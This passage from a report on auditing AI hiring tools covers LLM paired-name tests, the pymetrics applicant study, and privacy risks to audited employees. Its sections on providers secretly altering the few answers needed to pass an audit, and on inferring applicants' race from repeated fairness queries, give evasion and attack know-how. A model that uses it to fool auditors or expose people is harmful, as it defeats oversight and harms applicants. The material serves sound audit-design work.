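*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides a full worked example with 14 language models. The researchers took about 6,000 real job postings and wrote four pairs of invented candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model had to answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The researchers tested the models directly, using their own instructions, so the results may not apply to a vendor's product built on the same models.

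Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. In the other 22,628 pairs both candidates got the same answer, so they add nothing to the gap. The standard error is approximately

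√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

or 0.155 points here, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43. The formula treats the pairs as independent, although four of them share each job posting. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the interval by resampling whole postings, and got the same figures. They also used McNemar's test, which checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

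χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. But 14 tests at the 5% level have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive, if the tests are independent and no model is biased. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

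*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who planned 36 comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage before collecting data. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Whether the model rated candidates or ranked them made about as much difference as the demographic signals.

A statistically significant gap can also be too small to matter under the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for 91% of candidates, so its gap of 2.12 percentage points corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, output "yes" for only 25%. Its rate for men was 5.8 points lower than for women, which gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

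### How many profiles to write

Suppose an auditor wants to be able to detect a difference between selection rates of 60% and 48%, which is an impact ratio of 0.8. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With unrelated profiles for the two groups, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

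where p_A and p_B are the selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With the figures filled in,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2496) / 0.0144 ≈ 267

or 534 profiles altogether. Smaller differences need far more. Telling 60% from 58% would take about 9,500 profiles per group.

A sample of this size can show that the two rates differ, but not that the impact ratio is below 0.8, since here it is exactly 0.8.

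Pairing can reduce the work. If D is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different outcomes, the number of pairs needed is approximately

pairs = 7.84 × [ D − (p_A − p_B)² ] / (p_A − p_B)²

If the outcomes within a pair were unrelated, D would be about 50% and the auditor would still need 267 pairs. But two versions of the same CV usually get the same outcome. Suppose the outcomes differ in 20% of pairs, with 16% favouring group A and 4% favouring group B. The auditor then needs about 102 pairs, or 204 profiles, and perhaps a few more because the formula is rough when so few pairs have different outcomes.

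Pairing reduces the required sample size more when the system is more consistent. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs. A platform that scores the same CV differently each time will give different answers in more pairs, which raises D and the number of pairs required.

### What invented profiles miss

A paired test measures how a system responds to a signal when everything else is equal, which is seldom the case among real applicants. Suppose a system penalises career breaks, and the women who apply for a job have had more of them than the men. The man and woman in each invented pair have the same work history, so the test shows no gap, even though the system recommends real women less often. An auditor can also vary career breaks, but must first suspect that they matter, and needs data on real applicants to know how common they are.

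Real CVs also differ in wording and style between groups, and invented CVs may lack these differences. *Bias in the Tails* warns that the differences could amplify bias in deployed systems. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested invented CVs in an Australian setting, similarly notes that its results measure whether models can infer ethnicity and how sensitive the models are to the test's design, not how much discrimination there is in the population. Only results on real applicants, covered in the next section, can give actual selection rates.

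Some systems score material that is hard to invent. The games pymetrics used to assess applicants record how a person plays, and nobody knows how to produce the same gameplay "as a woman". A tool that reads an employee's work history from the employer's own records is just as hard to test with invented people, because they have no such records. Manatal advertises a feature that builds profiles of applicants from public social media. An invented applicant has no accounts to find, and if a real person has the same name, the software might collect information from that person's accounts.

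Other effects appear only when an employer uses the system. Employers set their own criteria, which can change scores in unexpected ways. When Privacy International added a language requirement to the legal officer listing on Manatal, the score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no languages. Auditors can't learn from a trial account which settings real customers choose, or how often their recruiters follow the software's advice. Small changes in scores can also alter a shortlist. Yashwant and colleagues found that average scores stayed within tolerance for every signal they tested, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results.

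### When a provider can recognise the audit

A provider that recognises an auditor's queries could change its answers to those queries alone, as Casper and colleagues warned. Privacy International's test was easy to notice, because it used ten copies of one CV and an account in the organisation's own name. Nothing suggests that either platform treated the organisation differently.

Meta did something close to this with its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. A December 2025 Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), describes what happened, drawing on internal company documents. In 2024 regulators in Japan were using the library to check how well Meta dealt with scam ads. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity, which would reduce fraud but cost it revenue. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity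 names that Japanese users most often searched for to find scams, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they went four days without finding any.

A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the requirement. Meta then extended the tactic to other countries, compiling lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

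Meta's spokesperson said this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The case does differ from one in which a provider gives auditors false answers, since the deleted ads could no longer harm anyone and regulators saw the same library as everyone else. But once Meta had removed the scam ads that regulators' searches were likely to find, regulators could infer little from a clean result about how many remained elsewhere.

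### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how easily a provider could cheat if it was willing to give false answers. The auditor sends an audit set, the inputs whose outputs will decide the finding, and fails the system if the demographic parity gap exceeds a tolerance. The provider returns its model's real answers except for a few that it changes. The least number of changes that can hide the problem is

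m = (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

rounded up. Each changed answer moves one group's selection rate by one divided by the size of that group, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect.

Suppose an audit set has 400 profiles, 200 from each group, and the gap is 0.01 above the tolerance. The provider needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers to pass. Unequal groups make cheating easier. In the first section's invented hiring example, recommending three more applicants from group B would change only 3 of the 500 answers and raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.80.

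To catch such changes, the auditor can include check items, which are inputs whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the provider changes one of those answers, the auditor notices. The chance of catching at least one change is

P = 1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

where n is the size of the audit set, m the number of changed answers, k the number of check items, and q the chance that the provider can't tell a check item from an ordinary query. With two changes among 400 answers and 50 check items that the provider can't recognise,

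P = 1 − (1 − 2/400)^50 ≈ 22%

A cheating provider would therefore get away with it almost four times out of five.

The auditor can learn the true answers to the check items beforehand by submitting them through the public service as an ordinary customer. An auditor who could do this for all 400 profiles would not need to announce the audit, so check items are useful when covert queries are slow or expensive, or when only an official audit can reach the system. Goyal and colleagues found that internal access also helps.

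### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol that stops the provider from knowing which answers count. It assumes a regulator with the power to impose it, and works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of inputs.
2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, a kind of fingerprint that lets the auditor detect any later change.
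3. The auditor secretly picks a random audit set from the candidates and retrieves those answers using private information retrieval. The auditor's request is an encrypted list that marks the wanted position in the table. The provider's computer combines this list with the whole table without decrypting it, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the retrieved answers.

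The provider doesn't learn which answers the auditor requested, and the auditor learns only those answers. The cryptography takes about a tenth of a second per request for a one-gibibyte table.

A provider that wants to cheat now has to improve its answers across the entire candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because a random audit set may happen to show a larger gap than the candidate set as a whole. To pass with probability 1 − δ, a sufficient number of changes is

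m = (gap − tolerance + √( 2·ln(4/δ) / n_min )) × N_min

rounded up, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set and N_min its size in the candidate set.

The researchers applied these formulas to models they had trained on three public datasets: credit card defaults, criminal risk assessments (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). The provider tried to hide half the gap, and the candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. The table shows three of their seven comparisons. The detection rates come from the formulas, not a live audit.

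| Dataset and trait | Changes needed, ordinary audit | Changes needed, hidden audit set | Chance of detection with 50 check items, ordinary audit | Chance of detection with 50 check items, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of changes rises about fourfold, but the chance of detection at most doubles, because it depends on the share of answers the provider changes and the candidate set is twice as large. That share doubles only because the provider is cautious. In all seven comparisons the safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so in the calculation the provider erases the whole gap, when it needed to hide only half. A bolder provider could hide only half and run no greater risk of detection than in an ordinary audit, but it would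 then fail about half the time, whereas in an ordinary audit it could be sure of passing.

The protocol helps little when one group is small, as in HateDay. The smaller language group makes up about 8% of that dataset, and even 50 check items would almost never expose the cheating. Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing a more balanced audit set.

Private information retrieval hides which candidate records the auditor chooses, but the provider still sees every record in full, including those the auditor never uses, because it has to run its model on all of them. If the records describe real applicants, the protocol exposes more people to the provider than an ordinary audit of the same size would. Invented profiles avoid this, but the candidate set also has to resemble the people the system normally deals with, which is a reason to use real records. Running the model on encrypted inputs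 would protect both the records and the auditor's choices, but it would take much more computation.

### Choosing informative queries

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor picks profiles at random. In active fairness auditing, the auditor uses earlier answers to choose the next query, and may need far fewer queries. Suppose that a system accepts anyone with enough years of experience, and the cut-off is somewhere between 1 and 16 years. The auditor could start with an applicant who has 8 years, see whether the system accepts them, and halve the remaining range with each query. This would find the cut-off in four queries, compared with 16 to test every value. Doing this once for men and once for women would show whether the cut-off differs between them.

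The shortcut depends on the auditor's assumption that the system follows a simple rule. If it doesn't, the four answers could be misleading. Finding the cut-off also means working out the provider's rule, which may be considered a trade secret by the provider. An auditor who takes this approach with a complicated model may end up building a copy of it.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to avoid this by learning only how the system treats different groups relative to one another. Their method estimates the largest gap between any two groups and indicates which kinds of applicants it is widest for. They also show that finding a small set of comparisons that would identify the underlying model is computationally hard in general. This gives the provider some protection against copying.

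One version of the method still works when a provider falsifies answers to hide a gap, provided that the chance of corruption stays below one half for each comparison. It therefore appears not to cover a provider that always falsifies the same few decisive answers, which is the most efficient way to cheat in Godinot and colleagues' analysis. Active selection also affects privacy differently from hiding the audit set, because an auditor who has to use real records can show the provider fewer of them by choosing queries well.

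## Testing outputs on real job applications

Outsiders can rarely calculate a hiring system's actual selection rates, because they don't get records of real applications. In the main exception, published in May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with computer games. The company gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The company's own researchers had reported no racial disparity large enough to prompt an investigation. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found such a disparity against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could test.

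### How pymetrics scores an applicant

Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. The software turns how they play into a set of numbers, which pymetrics stores and reuses for any further application within 330 days.

For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the client's staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 on how closely their gameplay resembles the staff's, and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers make the final decision, but with about 2,400 applications per position, they are unlikely to look closely at people the model didn't recommend.

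The models don't use race or gender as inputs. If the employer allows it, pymetrics asks about both in an optional survey. The researchers received each person's survey answers, game data and anonymous ID, and the date, employer, position, score and recommendation for each application. They did not receive names or try to guess anyone's race.

### One position, and two pooled

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if it had both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96, the two conditions from the first section. As an example with invented figures, suppose a bank and a warehouse use the same vendor.

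| Position | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank analyst | 600 | 360 (60%) | 150 | 63 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 200 | 100 (50%) | 300 | 186 (62%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 800 | 460 (57.5%) | 450 | 249 (55.3%) | 0.96 |

For the bank job, the impact ratio is 42/60 = 0.70. The selection rate for both groups together is 423/750 = 0.564, so

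z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √( 0.564 × 0.436 × (1/600 + 1/150) ) = 0.18 / 0.0453 ≈ 3.98

The bank job meets both conditions. The formula in the paper subtracts in the other order, which makes z negative for a disadvantaged group, so only its size matters. At the warehouse, Black applicants have the higher selection rate, and White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.81, just above the threshold. Pooling the two jobs gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.96 and a z of only 0.74. This makes the vendor look fair, although the warehouse's results don't help Black applicants to the bank.

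In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives a similar example and says it is roughly the pattern they found. The published figures suggest a milder version. Across all positions, the selection rate was 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so pooling reduced the gap without removing it. With roughly 640,000 applications from White applicants and 155,000 from Black applicants, z is around 40, so chance can't explain the difference. But the pooled data still pass the four-fifths rule because the ratio is above 0.8.

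Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants after correction for multiple tests, so strong reversals were rare. Much of the masking probably came from averaging a minority of bad positions with many acceptable ones.

Under the federal regulation quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a ratio of 0.90 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

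### Results position by position

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.870 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.839 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.916 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 0.962 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

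The researchers tested 772 of the 1,746 positions, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The 10.6% for Black applicants is a share of those 772 positions.

Because some positions would fail by chance, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. Each position has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system treated both groups alike. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the first k results. The correction aims to keep false alarms to no more than about 5% of these results on average, which would be about four of the 82. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers.

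To get the average impact ratio of 0.839, the researchers divided Black applicants' selection rate in each position by the highest rate of any group there, then averaged the results over positions. This differs from dividing 52.5 by 58.3, which gives 0.90. White applicants also average below 1, at 0.962, because they were not the most recommended group in every position. In the invented example, the same kind of average is 0.85 for Black applicants and 0.90 for White applicants, while the pooled ratio for Black applicants is 0.96.

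Grouping positions by occupation hid adverse impact almost as much as pooling all positions did. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, above the 0.8 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact. The only exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratios for Black and Asian applicants were below 0.8 for the occupation as a whole, but that occupation had at most ten tested positions for either group.

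The effect on applicants can be counted in two ways:

- 25.87% of *applications* from Black applicants (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact against them.
- 30.70% of Black *applicants* (36,921 people) applied to at least one such position.

The second share is higher because a person who applied to several positions counts as affected if any one of them had adverse impact. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the university's news summary, does not clearly distinguish the two shares when it says that 26% of Black applicants applied to these positions. For Asian applicants, the shares were 14.74% of applications and 18.53% of people.

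Both figures include many applicants whom the models recommended, so they don't measure how many people lost out. The researchers estimated the loss by calculating how many more applications the models would have recommended if they had selected applicants from each group at the same rate as the position's most selected group. The estimate was 11,513 for Black applicants, or 7.45% of all their applications, and 29,320 for Asian applicants.

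The researchers also analyzed race and gender together. Nearly 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with about 35% for Black men. Part of the increase over the figure for race alone may be statistical, because the highest selection rate tends to rise as more groups are compared. By gender alone, 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men.

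### The cost of splitting the data

Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each test, so the same impact ratio is less likely to be statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the regulation permits evidence from a longer period or from use of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Pooling can therefore be legitimate, but an auditor should pool only comparable data. The pymetrics data covered 1,746 positions but only 555 models, so positions that share a model are a natural place to start. The auditor should still check whether any single position has a disparity that doesn't show in the combined result.

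Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, but the guidance for New York City's hiring audit law appears to pool data across positions and employers.

### Rejection by every employer

A vendor that serves many employers can also reject the same person repeatedly. The researchers call it systemic rejection when the models recommend someone for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

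Some of this would happen by chance. If decisions are independent and position j has selection rate s_j, the probability of rejection from all k positions is

(1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × … × (1 − s_k)

If rejections were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people applying to four positions would be rejected by all of them, as would 0.02% of people applying to ten. The researchers used each position's actual rate and found more systemic rejection than independence would predict at every number of applications. The 4% figure represents about 21 of only 522 people.

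The cause is less certain. Some employers shared a model, and even different models scored the same stored game data, but some applicants may also have been poorly suited to all the jobs they chose. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed a study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, the rate of systemic rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the résumés were designed to be equally appealing, so no applicant was consistently weaker than the rest. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to sharing a vendor.

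In a simulation run at the researchers' request, pymetrics applied its models to a random sample of applicants, producing results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. To approximate the jobs each person might realistically want, the researchers then looked only at models that had assessed people with overlapping applications. Applicants would need to apply to 25 of these to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

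To measure systemic rejection, an auditor needs a persistent ID that links one person's applications to different employers. Impact ratios require only counts for each position. The ID makes the data more sensitive because it shows where and when each person looked for work and how each model rated them. An employer who recognised one application by its date and position could use the ID to find the person's other applications, perhaps including some made while working for that employer. People who apply often are easier to pick out. For example, only six people made exactly 19 applications. The data use agreement, covered in the next section, required de-identification and prohibited deliberate attempts to identify people. An auditor who wants only impact ratios should leave the ID out of the request.

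### The vendor's earlier checks

The earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers covered 60 jobs at 26 employers and about 400,000 candidates. The impact ratio for Black applicants compared with White applicants averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between models. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have fallen below 0.8. Publishing only the average could therefore hide the kind of problem that Bommasani and colleagues later found.

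The company also paid for an outside audit by researchers at Northeastern University, described in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). In the summer of 2020, the auditors set out to check whether the company tested its models against the four-fifths rule before using them. They had access that outsiders seldom get: source code, the working files for seven completed models, and the full data for one of those models.

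The auditors found that the code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data about a client's staff, but failed. The code alone would not have stopped a careless or dishonest data scientist from releasing an untested model, so pymetrics also required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had set out.

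Both studies can be right because of those limits. The company tested each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each demographic group. A model can pass the test on this group and still have adverse impact on the people who apply for a particular job. Wilson and colleagues raised this possibility and considered the company's later checks on real applicants a reasonable safeguard, but the audit didn't cover those checks or combinations of race and gender.

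The 2021 audit checked the vendor's procedure, whereas the 2026 study measured its results on real applicants. On their project page, Bommasani and colleagues say that earlier studies found little adverse impact because they pooled the vendor's data, and link to the 2021 audit. But pooling can't explain that audit's findings, because the auditors examined individual models.

To protect their independence, the auditors arranged for the company to pay the university a grant before it saw the findings, and they could publish whatever they found after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. But at the company's request, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' longer report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, omits its section on how the models are trained. Four of the academic paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's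 methods or results.

Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the amount of bias surprised her, because the vendor's published audits had led her to expect an example of best practice. She added that buyers tend to accept audits without questioning them. An employer who reads that a tool passed an audit should ask whether the auditor tested it on applicants for the job being filled.

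### Gaps in the data

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact because they could not count affected applicants who had not reported their race, and they excluded positions where too few applicants had reported it. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race tend to get different scores from those who don't.

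The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, or of how well the models predicted this. Under US law, a disparity can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer acted illegally. The employer may be able to show that the assessment is relevant to the job, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. The data also didn't include whom the employers hired. Some clients received finer rankings than the two categories in the study.

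The four-fifths rule is a US standard, but many of the applicants were outside the US, and the most common city in the data was London. For positions outside the US, the results measure a disparity but do not establish that US law applied.

The findings may not apply to other vendors, especially those that screen CVs. They also may not describe the current product, because the data end in 2022, the year pymetrics changed owners. It now belongs to Harver, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026).

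More recent data may be hard to get. Bommasani and colleagues warn that their findings could discourage companies from sharing data voluntarily or asking applicants about race. A vendor that never collects this information is harder to test. Pymetrics, which did collect it and let outsiders publish the results, received bad publicity. The researchers therefore suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

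## Protecting employees whose records are used in an audit

The pymetrics records described job applicants, most of whom the employers never met, but an audit of software that ranks staff for promotion uses records of people the employer sees every day. Managers and colleagues know who joined when, who works part-time and who has just left, so they can recognise people from details that would not identify them to a stranger. The groups are also small. A firm of 400 might have 30 employees with a declared disability, and only two or three in one department.

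An employer controls its employees' pay, promotion and dismissal, so a leak can harm them more than it would harm an applicant who can try elsewhere. A bias test also needs the details that many people would least like an employer to have, such as illness, religion or sexual orientation. People often don't volunteer such details even when less is at stake. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey.

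Missing answers can also distort the result. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that whether demographic data is missing sometimes depends on a person's group. If the employees who hide an illness are those with the most to fear from their managers, an audit of those who disclosed one may miss the worst treatment. Good protection can therefore make an audit more accurate if it persuades more employees to answer.

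### How the details get out

Sending records to an auditor creates a second copy, and the auditor's cloud provider may hold a third. Anyone who breaks into one of these systems gets the whole file. The data can also reach the employer. Suppose staff tell a survey firm about their disabilities in confidence, and the auditor then gives the employer a spreadsheet with one row per person to help it investigate a disparity. The employer now has information that staff gave only to the survey firm.

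Deleting the names from that spreadsheet does little to protect employees if it still contains their job titles and start dates. A company with 300 employees and 20 job titles, whose staff joined over ten years, has 200 possible combinations of title and start year. If each employee were equally likely to have any of these combinations, independently of the others, about 22% would be the only person with theirs. Recording the start quarter as well as the year raises the number of combinations to 800 and the share to about 69%. Employees in real companies are spread less evenly, so fifty sales assistants may be hard to tell apart, while the only lawyer is identifiable from the title alone.

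Publishing totals is safer than publishing individual rows, unless the cells of the table are small. If the software recommended neither of two deaf employees for promotion, a table showing this reveals both results to their colleagues. A larger cell can reveal as much when everyone in it had the same outcome, such as "0 of 12". Hiding a small cell may not be enough. If a table lists 60 employees, of whom 41 are white and 15 Black, and leaves the third group blank, readers can subtract to find that it has four members, so the auditor has to hide another figure as well.

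Comparing two reports can also expose someone who leaves, as it exposed the added applicant in the first section's example. In March, an auditor reports that 12 of the 31 people in a department have a disability. One woman leaves the department in April, as her colleagues know, and the May report gives 11 of 30. If nobody else joined, left or changed their answer, her colleagues can work out that she had a disability. A figure of 12 of 30 would have shown that she didn't. Rounding to whole percentages doesn't hide this, because the May figure would be 37% if she had a disability and 40% if she didn't. Rounding to the nearest 5% would still give 35% or 40%. Rounding to the nearest 10% would work here, but the figures would then be too coarse to show most changes in a department of this size.

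### Working out a person's race from fairness scores

Someone who relies on published reports has to wait for an employee to leave before comparing scores with and without that person's record. A developer who can request one fairness score after another can create a revealing difference deliberately, by choosing which models to submit. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) showed this for an arrangement that lenders often use, in which a model's developers are not allowed to see anyone's race. A compliance team holds that data and tells the developers the demographic parity gap of each model they submit. The risk is the same when an outside auditor holds the data and reports scores to the provider.

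Let N₁ be the number of people in the advantaged group and N₀ the number in the disadvantaged group. The developer submits a model, then a second one that accepts one more person and treats everyone else the same. The gap, which is the advantaged group's selection rate minus the other group's, changes by

+1/N₁ if that person is in the advantaged group, or −1/N₀ if not.

With 90 white people and 10 Black people in the test set, the gap either grows by 1.1 percentage points or shrinks by 10. The direction of the change alone reveals the person's race. Since the two models differ on only one person, they are about equally accurate, and the second needn't look suspicious.

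Finding everyone's race this way takes about as many queries as there are people. Hamman and colleagues needed fewer because they used compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of unknown values from a few measurements when most of the values are zero. It works best when one group is much smaller than the other. The number of queries grows in proportion to N₀ × ln(n/N₀), where N₀ is the size of the smaller group and n is the size of the test set. In an experiment on 100 people from a public dataset, about a tenth of whom were Black, they made 40 versions of one model by slightly changing its scores at random. The 40 gaps revealed the race of all 100 people. With 25 queries, the attack scored 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing. For 1,000 people, 400 queries were enough.

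Reporting only the size of the gap, without saying which group it favours, doesn't prevent the attack. The developer can still sort people into two groups, and the smaller one is usually the minority.

The attack works only if the answers are exact and the developer knows who is in the test set and chooses which models to submit. An auditor who tests the deployed model once and publishes one gap runs much less risk. But a provider trying in good faith to remove a disparity could collect many of the figures an attacker would want if it asks for a new score after every adjustment.

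Later research found that correcting a model for bias can itself leak information. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) tested models on three datasets before and after applying developers' methods for reducing bias. Existing attacks did not necessarily work better on the corrected models, but attacks that compared the two models' predictions consistently did better at inferring people's sensitive attributes and whether their records were in the training data. An employer that keeps the old version of a tool after an audit may be able to make that comparison.

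According to LinkedIn's report *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), the company uses differential privacy partly to address a related risk, which is that its own testers could work out members' race by comparing the results of several tests.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is a minimum group size. A minimum of ten would keep the two deaf employees out of the table, but it would not stop anyone from comparing 12 of 31 with 11 of 30. To prevent that, the auditor also has to check each new report against the earlier ones and refuse to report on groups that differ by only a few people. LinkedIn combines minimum sizes with legal approval and a ban on certain measurements. A minimum size leaves the smallest groups unreported, so nobody outside the audit learns whether the software disadvantages deaf staff. Adding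 them to a larger group of disabled employees may hide any disadvantage.

De-identification has a similar drawback. The company with 300 employees could replace its 20 job titles with five job families, and its ten start years with two five-year periods. That leaves ten combinations with an average of 30 people each. But testing each position separately revealed the adverse impact at pymetrics's clients, and merging job titles can hide it again. An auditor can avoid some of this loss by analysing exact titles inside a secure system and using broad categories only in anything released from it.

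A separate custodian can hold the demographic data, so that the people who build or use the software never see it. At LinkedIn, one team holds the race data, another holds the members' identities and the system's outcomes, and the two combine them under encryption. Hamman and colleagues' attack shows that a custodian who answers every question exactly can still reveal the data. The custodian therefore has to record past queries and limit new ones, which slows the work of fixing a model. Staff may also doubt that a custodian on the employer's payroll will keep their answers from the employer. An outside organisation, like the one Airbnb brought in for its measurements, may be easier to trust but involves one more party.

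#### Inferring race from names and addresses

An auditor who has no race data can estimate it. The usual method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places. For race r, surname s and area g,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all racial categories r′. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain area. Someone with that surname in that area has a 1.6/2.2 = 73% chance of being Black. The auditor doesn't assign this person a race, but counts them as 0.73 of a Black employee and 0.27 of a white one. With p_i as the probability that employee i belongs to a group, and y_i as 1 if the software recommends them and 0 if not, the group's estimated selection rate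 is

Σ p_i·y_i / Σ p_i

The method can make a disparity look smaller than it is. In a workforce split into two equal halves, for example, BISG might give each person in one half an 80% chance of being Black and each person in the other half a 10% chance, with both figures right on average. If the software recommends 60% of white employees and 45% of Black employees in each half, the true impact ratio is 0.75. But the estimated rates are 56.6% for white employees and 49.2% for Black employees, a ratio of 0.87, so the software appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The estimate would have been accurate if the software's recommendations had depended only on names and addresses.

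Osoba and colleagues list other known weaknesses, including narrow racial categories and errors related to age. LinkedIn's version uses census tables from 2010. BISG also can't show who has a disability. Employees don't have to answer a survey, but the auditor creates sensitive data about people who may have chosen not to disclose that information, and some of the data will be wrong. LinkedIn limits the risk of holding these estimates by calculating them only when it needs them, encrypting them immediately and deleting them after each measurement.

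#### Adding noise

Noise is the only one of these safeguards that can provide differential privacy. LinkedIn applies it to each survey answer before any calculation. With six racial categories, the system keeps a person's true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. At ε = 1 only 35% of answers stay true, and at ε = 3 about 80% do. This protects people even from someone who sees the altered answers, but it takes a large sample to get a useful average out of them.

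Adding noise only to the published total is much more accurate, but staff then have to trust whoever holds the true answers. Laplace noise on a count, as in the first section's example, has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1. The table shows how this noise affects a selection rate if the group's size is already public. If the size is secret, it needs noise too. The last column gives the ordinary sampling error for a rate of 50%, which exists even without noise.

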